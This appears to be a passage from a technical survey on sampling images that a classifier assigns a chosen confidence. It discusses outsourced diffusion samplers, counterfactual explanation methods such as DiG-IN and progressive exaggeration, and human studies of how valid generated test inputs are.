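Outsourced diffusion sampling (Venkatraman and colleagues) keeps the generator $g$ fixed and trains a small diffusion model to sample latent vectors from the posterior. The generator can be a VAE, a GAN or a flow. Venkatraman and colleagues proved that $g(z)$ follows the posterior over outputs if $z$ is drawn with probability proportional to $p(z)\,r(g(z))$, where $r$ is the likelihood.

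There are no examples of such vectors to train on, but we can calculate $p(z)\,r(g(z))$ for any $z$. The new model starts from noise and reaches $z$ along a path $\tau$ of 25 steps. Its training loss for each path, known as trajectory balance, is

$$
\mathcal L(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\;p_F(\tau)}{p(z)\,r(g(z))\;p_B(\tau\mid z)}\right)^2 .
$$

Here $p_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the model takes this path, and $p_B(\tau\mid z)$ is the probability of the same path under a fixed process that starts at $z$ and adds noise. The number $Z$ is learned along with the model.

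The loss works because of a short argument. If it is zero for every path, then

$$
Z\,p_F(\tau) = p(z)\,r(g(z))\,p_B(\tau\mid z).
$$

The probabilities $p_B(\tau\mid z)$ sum to one over all paths $\tau$ that end at $z$. Summing both sides over these paths therefore shows that the model outputs $z$ with probability $p(z)\,r(g(z))/Z$, which is the posterior.

In the earlier example with pictures A and B, the total weights are 0.15 and 0.25, so $Z$ should be 0.4. Suppose, for simplicity, that each picture has only one path, and that the model produces each picture half the time. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 0.2/0.15 for A and 0.2/0.25 for B. Both ratios equal one only when the model produces A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5% of the time.

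$Z$ estimates the average likelihood under the prior. If we scale the likelihood to have a maximum of one, this average is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, about 1/150 in the two-class example with $\sigma=0.05$. Unlike MCMC, the method therefore also estimates how rare the target is, although the estimate can be bad if the model is badly trained.

The loss uses only the values of the likelihood, so it doesn't need gradients from the classifier or the generator. The training paths can also come from any source. Venkatraman and colleagues reused earlier samples from a buffer so that the model would keep sampling regions it had already found.

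### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

For CIFAR-10, Venkatraman and colleagues used a classifier's probability for one of the ten classes as the likelihood. They raised it to the fourth power, which disfavours ambiguous images, as a guidance weight of 4 does. They compared their method with HMC and with adjoint matching, which uses gradients to retrain the flow itself. The table shows averages over the ten classes.

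| Generator | Method | Average log-probability of the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | No condition | −5.37 | 97.14 |
| GAN | HMC | −3.26 | 75.33 |
| GAN | Outsourced diffusion | −3.84 | 68.12 |
| Flow | No condition | −5.88 | 84.79 |
| Flow | HMC | −2.80 | 46.69 |
| Flow | Adjoint matching | −3.09 | 19.45 |
| Flow | Outsourced diffusion | −3.35 | 34.28 |

HMC's samples matched the chosen prediction better, but outsourced diffusion produced sets of images closer to the real ones. Outsourced diffusion's FID was lower in all ten classes with the flow and in eight with the GAN. A likely reason is that each HMC chain explored only a small part of the posterior. Adjoint matching had by far the lowest FID, but it works only for certain flows.

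The log-probabilities are surprisingly low. An average of −3.35 corresponds to a typical probability of 3.5%, while a uniform guess would give 10%. A few samples that miss the class badly could pull the average down, or the scores may include the fourth power. The figures are useful for comparing the methods, but we can't tell from them how often a sample has the requested class or whether any method samples the posterior in the right proportions.

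Venkatraman and colleagues kept only 90 samples from each hour-long HMC chain with the flow because neighbouring samples were so similar. Training the outsourced model took about five hours, after which new samples took very little time. At these rates, training the model is faster than running HMC if the user wants more than about 450 samples for one target.

HMC did much worse on larger images. For 256 × 256 faces, the likelihood came from a network that scores how well an image fits a caption, such as "an old man". With a GAN that has 512 latent entries, the average score was −1.52 without a condition, −0.62 with HMC and 1.23 with outsourced diffusion. With a VAE that has 5,120 latent entries, the scores were −1.94, −1.20 and 0.98. The samples from outsourced diffusion were less varied, with a diversity score of 0.26 for both generators, compared with 0.31 for HMC with the GAN and 0.30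 with the VAE. Some loss of variety is expected when more of the images fit the caption, so the lower diversity does not prove that the model missed parts of the posterior.

Training can also be unstable. In an experiment on protein structures, where the score had no usable gradient, the model sometimes collapsed during training. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore saved the model every 100 iterations and kept the version with the highest score. That version scored 0.42, compared with −0.64 for a random walk, and took half the computing time. But choosing the version with the highest score favours a model that samples mostly from the highest-scoring region, even if the posterior is spread more widely.

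To get a chosen prediction, we would use the relaxed likelihood as $r$. With a target of 0.5 and $\sigma=0.05$, its logarithm is −50 for an image the classifier is certain about, so the squared loss could be in the thousands early in training. Starting with a larger $\sigma$ would probably help. Venkatraman and colleagues similarly raised the power on the classifier's probability gradually from 2 to 4.

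### Discrete latent vectors

*Discrete Diffusion Samplers and Bridges* (Carter, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to generators that describe an image with a short list of symbols instead of continuous numbers. Its MNIST generator uses 16 symbols with eight possible values each, for about 280 trillion combinations. The sampler starts with all 16 positions hidden and fills them in over several steps, using the same kind of loss.

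A classifier supplied the condition, such as "an odd digit" or one particular digit. The example images show the requested digits and look similar to samples from the true posterior. This is encouraging, but a few images are weak evidence that the proportions are right, and a class condition is easier to satisfy than an even split.

Carter and colleagues tested coverage more carefully on artificial distributions with known answers. One had 40 separate peaks, which they encoded as 32 binary digits. They measured the distance between generated and true samples, where lower is better:

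- 2,143 when the model trained only on its own current samples
- 114 when it also reused earlier samples from a buffer
- 4.3 when short random walks improved the buffered samples as well
- 4.9 for Metropolis-Hastings without a learned model, with large differences between runs

Only the model with both the buffer and the random walks found all 40 peaks. A learned sampler can therefore miss most of a distribution, and running short Markov chains during training is one way to prevent this. Carter and colleagues also cite four other recent proposals for sampling the latent posterior.

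### Choosing a method

| Method | Exactness | Gradients | Cost of a new target | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Exact in the long run | None | New chains | Poor in large latent spaces |
| HMC | Exact in the long run | Classifier and generator | New chains | Chains may stay in one region |
| Plug and Play | Not exact | Classifier and generator | New search, about 200 steps each | Below that of real images |
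| Classifier guidance | Approximate | Classifier, often denoiser too | One guided generation per image | Low with strong class guidance |
| Outsourced diffusion | Exact only with perfect training | None | Hours of training, then very little | Good, but may miss regions |

If the latent vector has only a few entries, direct draws or Markov chains are usually better, since neither needs a trained sampler.

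For large images, the choice between guidance and outsourced diffusion depends mostly on how many samples the user wants. Guidance suits someone who has a diffusion model and wants a few images for each of many targets. Outsourced diffusion is better for thousands of samples with one target, or for a classifier that returns only probabilities. The model it trains can also take the target as an extra input, so that one training run covers many targets, but this makes training harder. Outsourced diffusion is a poor fit for slow renderers, because at 3.75 seconds per CLEVR scene, 10,000 training examples would take more than ten hours to render.

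It is possible to correct a learned sampler's errors to some extent. For each sample, we calculate the weight

$$
v = \frac{p(z)\,r(g(z))\,p_B(\tau\mid z)}{p_F(\tau)},
$$

which is large if the model produces the sample too rarely. Carter and colleagues use such weights to decide which earlier samples to train on again, but we can also use them to reweight the finished samples. With perfect training, all the weights are equal. If a few are much larger than the rest, the set contains far less information than its size suggests. Equal weights are not proof of success, however, since a region that the model never visits contributes no weights at all. Direct draws that happen to match the target provide an independent check: if they include a kind of image that is missing from the learned sampler's output, the sampler has missed part of the posterior.

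## Moving a given input to a chosen confidence

Sometimes the user already has an image and wants to know what change to it would make the classifier respond differently. A radiologist might have a chest X-ray that a classifier labels healthy with confidence 0.9, and ask for the most similar plausible X-ray that it would label healthy with confidence 0.5. Researchers call such an image a counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual.

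We can find one by searching over latent vectors. Let $z_0$ be the latent vector of the starting image and $t$ the requested confidence. We then minimise

$$
J(z) = \frac{(f(g(z)) - t)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \lambda\,\lVert z - z_0\rVert^2 .
$$

The first term penalises a gap between the prediction and the target, and the second penalises distance from the starting image. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the objective is the height function from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, except that the prior's bell curve is centred on $z_0$ instead of zero. The search returns the most probable point of this new posterior rather than a random draw from it.

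The weight $\lambda$ affects how close the search gets to the requested confidence. In the two-class example, suppose we start at $x = -1.5$, where the confidence in B is 0.002, and request 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.05$. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$, the search ends just short of $x = 0$, at a confidence of 0.496. With $\lambda = 50$, the penalty for moving outweighs the penalty for missing the target, so the search stops at $x = -1.48$ and the confidence barely changes.

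A counterfactual shows a change that would alter one decision, but not which inputs with that prediction are common. In the example with thin and thick inputs, two-thirds of the posterior samples for an even split are thin. If we ran the search from every input in the data, each one would keep its style, because changing style only adds distance, so half of the resulting images would be thin and half thick. The search would also produce an ambiguous image for every confident input, although only about 1% of the inputs in the original example are ambiguous.

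### Searching near the starting image

A VAE's encoder supplies $z_0$, but a GAN has no encoder. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, therefore trained an "inverter", a second network that estimates the latent vector of a real image. Instead of requesting a particular confidence, they looked for the nearest latent vector that changes the predicted class:

$$
z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert z - z_0\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad \text{class}(g(z)) \neq \text{class}(x).
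$$

Their search draws 5,000 random vectors near $z_0$ and runs the generator and the classifier on each. If any of them change the class, it returns the one closest to $z_0$. If none do, it widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. A second version, which was about four times as fast, starts with a wide range and narrows it. Neither version needs gradients, so both also work on a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

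On 100 MNIST test images, the average distance moved in latent space was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Both distances are short compared with the typical distance of about 11 between two random latent vectors with 64 entries. The changes were often easy to describe. For example, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet predict a 3. The method also works on text, where the more accurate of three classifiers again required larger changes.

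Zhao and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and average distance across 80 digit classifiers, and suggested using the distance to evaluate a classifier without labelled data. This seems risky as a general rule, since a classifier that labelled every image a 3 would never change its prediction but would be only about 10% accurate. The measured distance is also only an upper bound, because 5,000 random draws can easily miss the closest change in 64 dimensions.

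Longer moves may also change the digit itself, in which case the classifier is right to change its prediction. In a small pilot study with 20 digits, participants said that 88% of the images made for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those for LeNet. They were not asked which digit they saw, so the study doesn't show how many of the new predictions were mistakes.

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses nearly the same objective to test software, but searches the latent space of a VAE with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many noisy copies of $z_0$. In each generation, it combines parts of different vectors, adds a little noise, and keeps the vectors with the lowest score. The score is the distance from the starting image if the predicted class has changed, and infinity otherwise. Minimising it finds images just across the decision boundary, where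 predictions are often nearly even, although the score doesn't include a target confidence. To target a chosen confidence, one could make the score infinite whenever the prediction is more than, say, 0.05 away from it.

To check that the images were near the boundary, Kang and colleagues switched off random parts of the network and measured how much its predictions varied. On MNIST, the variability was 0.75 for 10,000 generated images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. This is reasonable evidence that the network's predictions for the generated images are unstable, but not that people would find those images ambiguous, for which the study offers only a few examples.

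They also measured how often the search reached a particular class. When they deliberately mixed up the labels of 0s and 1s in the training data, the success rate between those two digits rose well before the test error rate did. A developer could use this to find pairs of classes that a network is at risk of confusing.

### A generator that shifts the prediction

A trained network can replace the search. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) trains one to predict the new latent vector in one pass from a GAN's latent vector and the requested output. Its loss has the same two parts as $J$, one for the requested output and one for the distance moved.

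*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) had earlier trained the image generator itself to shift a classifier's confidence by a requested amount $\delta$. The method divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. An encoder $E$ compresses the image $x$, and the generator $G$ produces the edited image $x_\delta = G(E(x), c)$, where $c$ is the bin that contains $f(x)+\delta$. A user who requests each bin in turn gets a series of images that crosses the decision boundary.

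The training loss is

$$
\lambda_{\text{GAN}}\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_f\mathcal L_f + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,(\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal L_{\text{cyc}}),
$$

with weights of 1, 1 and 100. The terms work as follows.

- $\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}$ is the usual contest between a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator also receives the bin, so it judges whether an image looks like a real one with that confidence.
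- $\mathcal L_f$ contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the requested confidence $q$ and the obtained confidence $p$, which is $q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. It is zero when the two agree and about 0.22 if the user requests 0.5 and gets 0.8. A further term tells the discriminator that the bins have an order.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - G(E(x), c_0)\rVert_1$, where $c_0$ is the bin of the original image. A request for no change should return the original.
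- $\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}} = \lVert x - G(E(x_\delta), c_0)\rVert_1$. Editing an image and then reversing the edit should also return the original.

Training requires the classifier's gradient, but each later edit takes only one pass through the encoder and generator.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, which contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and CheXpert, which contains 224,000 chest X-rays. The classifiers predicted whether a person was smiling, whether they were young, and whether an X-ray showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Singla and colleagues compared the requested and obtained confidence only in plots and gave no average error. They described the match as almost perfect for age but less good for smiling and cardiomegaly. In all three cases, the obtained confidence rose with the requested one. The method is therefore accurate enough to show the direction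 of a change, but someone who needs a confidence of exactly 0.5 would have to check it by running the classifier on the edited image.

Heart size defines the condition, so the edited X-rays can be checked against medical knowledge. Average heart size in the edited images increased with the requested confidence, although the generator was given no instruction to change the heart. Healthy X-rays edited to look abnormal had significantly larger hearts than before, but the sizes still differed statistically from those in real abnormal X-rays.

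The method is limited to a single series of edits per image. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that a classifier's prediction may change for several reasons, and that this generator finds only one of them. The paper's comparisons include a modified version whose generator takes an extra input that selects among several ways of changing the prediction.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Diffusion models can edit detailed photographs. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) guides the denoising process with the classifier's gradient and penalises distance from the original image. To avoid the invisible changes that fool ordinary classifiers, it keeps the gradient close to that of an adversarially robust model, which is trained to resist such changes. This makes the edits more meaningful, but also partly dependent on a model other than the one under study.

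Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, removed the need for a robust model. They used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, with a sampler that adds no fresh noise. The finished image is then a fixed function of the starting noise and the encoded text, and gradients can improve both. To turn a photograph of a dog on a beach into a cat, the method works in these steps:

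1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. An inversion procedure finds the starting noise and other inputs that reproduce the photograph.
3. The method replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption and reuses the model's record of which words affected which parts of the image. This keeps the layout roughly the same.
4. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to the dog.
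5. An optimiser adjusts the noise and the encoded text to raise the classifier's confidence in "cat" while keeping the background unchanged.

For a target class $y$, the last step maximises

$$
\log f_y(x) - w\,\lVert (1-S)\odot(x - x_{\text{start}})\rVert^2 ,
$$

where $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A similar penalty applies to the compressed version of the image. The first term pushes the confidence towards 1. As with Plug and Play, the relaxed log-likelihood can replace it if we want another value.

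Editing the caption is not enough to reach a chosen confidence. Changing "Walker hound" to "redbone", another breed of hound, left the classifier's confidence in the new breed at 0.00, and the optimisation then raised it to 0.99. The optimisation also raised the confidence from 0.02 to 0.99 for a cabbage changed into a cauliflower. These are selected examples, but they show why a method has to use the classifier itself, not only a text description of the target class. Augustin and colleagues also averaged the gradient over random crops of the image, with noise added, to discourage invisible changes.

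They then compared the method with the 2022 one in a study with 30 volunteers and 30 randomly chosen pairs of edits.

| Judgement | 2022 method | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| It changes mainly the object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| It is the better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The improvement in realism is large, but the study left out every case where either method reached a confidence below 0.8. The table therefore covers only successful edits and doesn't show how often each method succeeds.

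The edits can also help explain mistakes. CLIP, a model that can classify images by comparing them with class names, labelled 14% of ImageNet's viaduct test images as steel arch bridges. When Augustin and colleagues edited some of these images towards the correct class, the shape of the arches changed. CLIP therefore seems to rely on the shape of the arch rather than on whether the bridge is made of steel.

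The same optimisation can search for images on which two classifiers disagree. It starts from a generated picture of a class and maximises the difference between the two classifiers' confidences. This search revealed that CLIP labels a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then searched a large collection of web images and found many real photographs with the same error. They found only a few for another error, in which CLIP labels pictures of a bar in outer space as a "space bar". Searching the web images gives some idea of whether an error occurs in real photographs, which an edited image alone does not.

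### Changes the classifier did not need

An edited image can differ from the original in ways that did not affect the prediction. Some details change because the generator cannot rebuild the image perfectly. The generator may also add features that usually accompany the requested prediction, like the grass under the lawn mower. In progressive exaggeration, if most smiling people in the data are women, the discriminator may score an edit as more realistic when it adds feminine features along with the smile.

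Singla and colleagues tested for such changes. A face-recognition model matched the edited image to the original person in 85.3% of cases for smiling and 72.2% for age. X-rays were harder to preserve, and the edits altered details such as the shape of the collarbones. A high match rate can be misleading, however. Removing the divergence term from the loss for age raised the rate to 99.4%, probably because the generator no longer had to change the classifier's prediction as much.

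They also trained two smile classifiers, one on data in which all the smiling people were men and one on data balanced by gender. They then used a separate classifier to check whether each edit had changed the person's apparent gender.

| Requested change | Gender changed, biased classifier | Gender changed, balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| To smiling | 12% | 7% |
| To not smiling | 35% | 8% |

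The higher rates for the biased classifier suggest that the method can detect a reliance on gender. But the balanced classifier probably relied little on gender, so much of the remaining 7% to 8% may be unneeded changes or errors by the gender classifier. People who saw edits for the biased classifier chose "smile and gender" over "smile" only 12.5% of the time, so a user with no balanced classifier for comparison could easily miss the bias.

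Singla and colleagues used a classifier with five outputs, including age, smiling and black hair. They edited one attribute at a time and counted how often the others changed. This reveals side effects only on labelled attributes.

Some methods limit where changes can occur. DiG-IN's penalty discourages changes to the background, and *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only inside a region fixed in advance. These restrictions make an edit easier to interpret, but they can hide the real reason for a prediction. If a classifier recognises fiddler crabs partly by the sand around them, an edit that preserves the background won't show this. Augustin and colleagues therefore also reversed the mask, keeping the object fixed while they raised or lowered the activation of a chosen unit in the network. For one unit, this added or removed sand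 around a fiddler crab, and the confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly while the crab itself stayed nearly the same.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) proposes using causal guidance to steer the edits. With any of these methods, the user can test a suspicious change by restoring that part of the original image and running the classifier again. If the prediction hardly moves, the change was probably unnecessary, although it may be one of two changes that are each enough to produce the prediction.

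### Exploring the latent space by hand

A user can also explore the latent space instead of asking for one nearest image. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) presents LAPEX, an interactive system for doing this. LAPEX trains a VAE on the classifier's training images and displays their latent vectors as points on a two-dimensional map. When the user selects a place between the points, LAPEX decodes it into an image and shows the classifier's prediction. The user can also follow a path from one image to another and see where the prediction changes.

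For each training image, LAPEX can show the prediction for both the original and the VAE's reconstruction. If the two predictions differ, the VAE has changed something that matters to the classifier, and any counterfactual that starts from the reconstruction is suspect. Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that the map does not faithfully show the classifier's decision boundaries and that some generated images may be unlike the data. They consider images between known points safer than images beyond them, but even a path between two clear digits can pass through blurred mixtures.

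In a study with 16 computer scientists, Vanbrabant and colleagues compared LAPEX with a map that showed only existing images. LAPEX substantially improved participants' reasoning about what would change a prediction, but the fixed map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly.

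## Checking the samples: houses, rockets and digits

A sampler can run without an error message and still return useless pictures. Four checks catch most failures:

- Prediction: run the classifier on each sample and compare its output with the target.
- Plausibility: see whether the sample is a reasonable draw from the data prior or lies far out in its tails.
- Variety: look for samples that are near-copies of one another.
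- Validity: ask people whether they would accept the samples as inputs of the right kind, such as handwritten digits.

A computer can do the first three checks, which compare the samples with the target, the prior and each other. The check with people also tests the prior itself, because if the generator often makes smudges, a smudge can pass the other checks.

### Drawings with known rules

Booth and colleagues began their January 2020 study with the hand-coded houses and rockets. Their program draws the three sizes from normal distributions restricted to positive values, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of each size.

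| Size | Rocket | House |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle width | 10 ± 5 | 30 ± 10 |
| Rectangle height | 30 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 |
| Triangle height | 8 ± 2 | 10 ± 2 |

They trained a convolutional neural network on 16,000 of these drawings, slightly blurred, and reported 97.3% accuracy. They then used the Dirichlet relaxation to sample drawings for three targets.

| Target | Average confidence | Lowest confidence |
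|---|---|---|
| 99.9% house | 94.9% house | 84.1% |
| 99.9% rocket | 94.9% rocket | 86.4% |
| Even split | 51.0% | Not given |

The confident samples fall about five points short of the target on average, and even the worst clearly get the intended prediction. The 51.0% average is weaker evidence, because it could also come from half the drawings being at 95% and half at 7%. The study's plot of the samples beside 3,000 direct draws is more informative. It shows many more posterior samples than direct draws in the ambiguous range, defined as confidence between 45% and 55%.

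Because the distributions are known, we can also work out what the classifier should have predicted. For a rectangle of width $w$ and a triangle of height $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$
\log\frac{P(\text{house})}{P(\text{rocket})} \approx \frac{3w^2-20w-500}{200} + \frac{t-9}{2} - 0.71 .
$$

When the triangle height is 9, for example, the correct answer is an even split at a width of about 18.3. A classifier that followed this formula would give about 1.7% of drawings a confidence between 45% and 55%, or roughly 50 of the 3,000 direct draws.

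The rectangle's height does not appear in the formula because it has the same distribution for houses and rockets. Yet Booth and colleagues noticed that many of their ambiguous samples were extreme drawings, such as ones with a very short rectangle. If this impression is right, the classifier was using height even though it carries no information about the class, perhaps because it relied on the rectangle's proportions instead of its width. We could not reach this conclusion with photographs, because nobody knows the correct probability for a picture that a classifier splits evenly between corgi and bread.

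The formula also casts doubt on the 97.3% accuracy. About 12% of houses are narrower than 18.3 and about 5% of rockets are wider, so the classes overlap. Even the best possible classifier, which would also use the triangle, would classify only about 93% of new drawings correctly. Either the study's drawings came from somewhat different distributions than the published ones, or the accuracy was measured on the network's training drawings.

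### Adding a circle

Booth and colleagues then kept the same classifier but changed the prior. The new program placed a circle at a random position on each drawing. These circles had an average radius of 20, and the training drawings had contained none. The program still recorded whether the drawing underneath was a house or a rocket, so the researchers could measure accuracy.

They sampled again for the same three targets and found only small changes. Average confidence fell by 1.6% for rockets and rose by 1.1% for houses, and accuracy did not change for either. For the ambiguous drawings, average confidence rose by 4.9%, and accuracy was 15% higher with circles than without.

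The small changes in confidence are weak evidence of how circles affect the classifier. The sampler was set up to find drawings with the target confidence, so it would have avoided any whose confidence the circle had changed much. A direct test would add circles to ordinary drawings and compare the predictions before and after. The unchanged accuracy is more useful because it shows that confident predictions were just as reliable on the new drawings.

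Booth and colleagues called the 15% rise in accuracy curious. Perhaps some of these drawings were clear houses or rockets that only the circle made ambiguous, and the classifier still favored the correct class. The rise could also be chance, since with 50 drawings in each set, the difference would have a standard error of about 10 points.

### How close the digits came

For MNIST, Booth and colleagues used a VAE and a GAN and three targets: 0.1 for every digit, the 0.46 target for 1 and 7, and the same target for 8 and 9. They measured the match with the average deviation

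$$
\Delta = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big|\,p_l - f(x_i)_l\,\big| ,
$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $L$ is the number of classes. The last column of the table gives the score of a picture that the classifier is certain is one of the target digits.

| Target | VAE | GAN | Certain of one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits | 1.83% | 5.93% | 18% |
| 1 against 7 | 6.22% | 7.92% | 10.8% |
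| 8 against 9 | 7.66% | 5.31% | 10.8% |

All six results look small only because the formula divides by ten. If the classifier is certain that a picture is a 1, its prediction differs from the 1-against-7 target by 0.54 for the 1, 0.46 for the 7 and 0.01 for each of the other eight digits. These differences add up to 1.08, so a completely unambiguous picture has a deviation of 10.8%. If the classifier were certain about every picture and all ten digits were equally common, unselected pictures would have an average deviation of 18% for each of the three targets.

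The sampler therefore moved the predictions towards the target in every run, but not always very far. The VAE's 1.83% is a close match, the same as if one digit had a probability of 19% and the others 9% each. The GAN's 5.93% is the same as if one digit had a probability of 40% and the others about 7% each.

The results for pairs are worse. If the two chosen digits share all the probability, a deviation of 6.22% corresponds to a split of 77 to 23, and 7.92% to a split of 86 to 14. But the average deviation would also be about 6.2% if half the pictures were split evenly and half were obvious 1s or 7s, so it would be better to report the share of samples within a fixed distance of the target.

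The measure also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the largest possible average deviation is 0.2%, so every sampler would appear excellent. The total variation distance avoids this problem. For ten digits, it is five times the average deviation, which gives 9% for the VAE's ten-way target and between 27% and 40% for the pairs.

The VAE's ten-way samples had the lowest deviation from the target prediction, but they were often poor pictures, with faint digits laid on top of one another. Its samples for pairs of digits looked more like handwriting. Most of those between 1 and 7 had a short but visible horizontal stroke, and those between 8 and 9 generally had a lower loop smaller than the upper one.

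### Plausible and varied digits

To check whether the samples were plausible, Booth and colleagues plotted the VAE's latent vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The ten-way samples were near the middle of the plot, which the team took as a sign of high probability under the prior. The samples for the pairs were in smaller regions but still among the prior draws.

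This is only rough evidence, because t-SNE does not preserve distances from the centre. The sum of the squared latent entries is a more reliable check. For five entries with a standard normal prior, this sum averages 5 and exceeds 11.1 in only 5% of prior draws, so the generator would very rarely make a picture with a sum of 25 by itself. Such a sample doesn't necessarily mean that the sampler has failed, since the target prediction may occur only in the tails of the prior.

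The GAN's samples failed the check for variety. Fewer than ten distinct latent vectors remained after resampling, so the GAN's deviations in the table were calculated from only a handful of distinct images. Booth and colleagues suggested that such a lack of variety could help to identify overconfident classifiers, but unconverged chains can also cause it. Drawing a large batch of random digits directly from the GAN would help to distinguish the two causes. If the batch contains many varied ambiguous digits, the problem is the sampler.

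### What people accept

The January 2020 study had no human judges. The best evidence on whether people accept generated pictures comes from software testing, where researchers build tools that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong. These tools do not sample from a posterior, but many use the same kinds of generator.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one that a person can confidently give a label from the task. A valid digit need not look realistic or have the same label as the digit the tool started from. The tools usually keep the original label, so when one turns a 5 into a clear 6, it counts the classifier's correct answer of 6 as a mistake.

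Riccio and Tonella compared five tools by asking 220 people recruited online to judge the pictures they produced. Two people judged each picture, and the study dropped pictures on which they disagreed about validity. Two of the tools searched the latent space of a generator or changed its early layers. On MNIST, 99% to 100% of their pictures were valid, but only 54% to 58% of the valid ones kept their label. On photographs of house numbers, 90% of the pictures from SINVAD, the VAE-based tool by Kang and colleagues, were valid, but only 9% of those kept their label, so the classifier's predictions were probably correct for most of the reported mistakes.

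Maryam and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 364 people and newer generators. For the larger mutation size, the table combines their two human judgements to show how many of the apparent mistakes were both valid and still of the original class.

| Data | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
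| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

On the first three datasets, fewer than half of the apparent mistakes were usable, whichever generator produced them. With the diffusion model, 86% were usable for pizza but only 53% for teddy bears, so a validity rate measured on one class may not hold for another.

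### Why apparent mistakes are often invalid

Some studies report much higher figures. *DILLEMA* (2025) edits existing images and tests classifiers on the results. In a random sample of 300 edited ImageNet pictures, people found only one that no longer matched its label.

How the pictures were selected may explain much of the difference. *DILLEMA* sampled from all its edited pictures, while Maryam and colleagues judged only those that had changed the classifier's answer. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures show the wrong class, and a classifier labels 99% of all pictures by what they really show. Nearly all of the wrong-class pictures will then look like classifier mistakes, and so will 1% of the others. About half of the apparent mistakes therefore come from the generator's errors, even though 99% of its pictures show the right class. Level-set sampling also selects pictures by their prediction,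 so a generator's overall validity rate is a poor guide to the validity of samples with a rare target prediction, and the user has to check those samples separately.

People may also accept a picture because it has barely changed. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, DLFuzz, a tool that adds slight noise to the pixels, produced digits that were all valid, and 99% of them kept their label. Such pictures can still be very unlikely under the data prior, like the doctored photographs that the prior is supposed to exclude, so human acceptance cannot replace the plausibility check.

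The same caution applies to HyNeA, a method that Weissl, Riccio and colleagues tested on ten ImageNet classes in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026). HyNeA generates a picture with a diffusion model, then attaches a trainable network that alters the diffusion model's internal activations. It adjusts this network for each picture until the classifier gives a chosen wrong class. A penalty on changed pixels keeps the result close to the original. Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which mixes the latent vectors of a GAN, and with the diffusion-based search by Maryam and colleagues.

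| Method | Kept its label | Realism, from 0 to 1 | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 78.7% | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 28.7% | 0.388 | 7.5% |
| Search by Maryam and colleagues | 46.3% | 0.438 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to be convincing, but part of it probably comes from making smaller changes. The study had only 20 usable responses, and agreement between the raters was no better than fair. The last row is based on four pictures, because the older search covered only two of the ten classes. With so few pictures, it does not contradict the higher figures that Maryam and colleagues found.

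Weissl and colleagues also compared the realism ratings with FID while varying HyNeA's learning rate. Settings that produced images people rated as more realistic tended to have a better FID, with a rank correlation of 0.82. FID may therefore be a useful substitute for human ratings when tuning a generator, but it scores sets of images, so it can't be used to check whether a particular sample is valid.

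### Trading variety for validity

With some generators, the user can make pictures more typical by pulling latent vectors towards their average $\bar w$:

$$
w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w-\bar w).
$$

At $\psi=1$ the latent vectors are unchanged, and at $\psi=0$ they all become the average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested this method, called truncation, on StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. For each setting they collected 25 pictures that had changed the classifier's answer, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. Variety in the table is the average perceptual distance between pairs of accepted pictures (higher is better).

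| $\psi$ | MNIST accepted | MNIST variety | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-10 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
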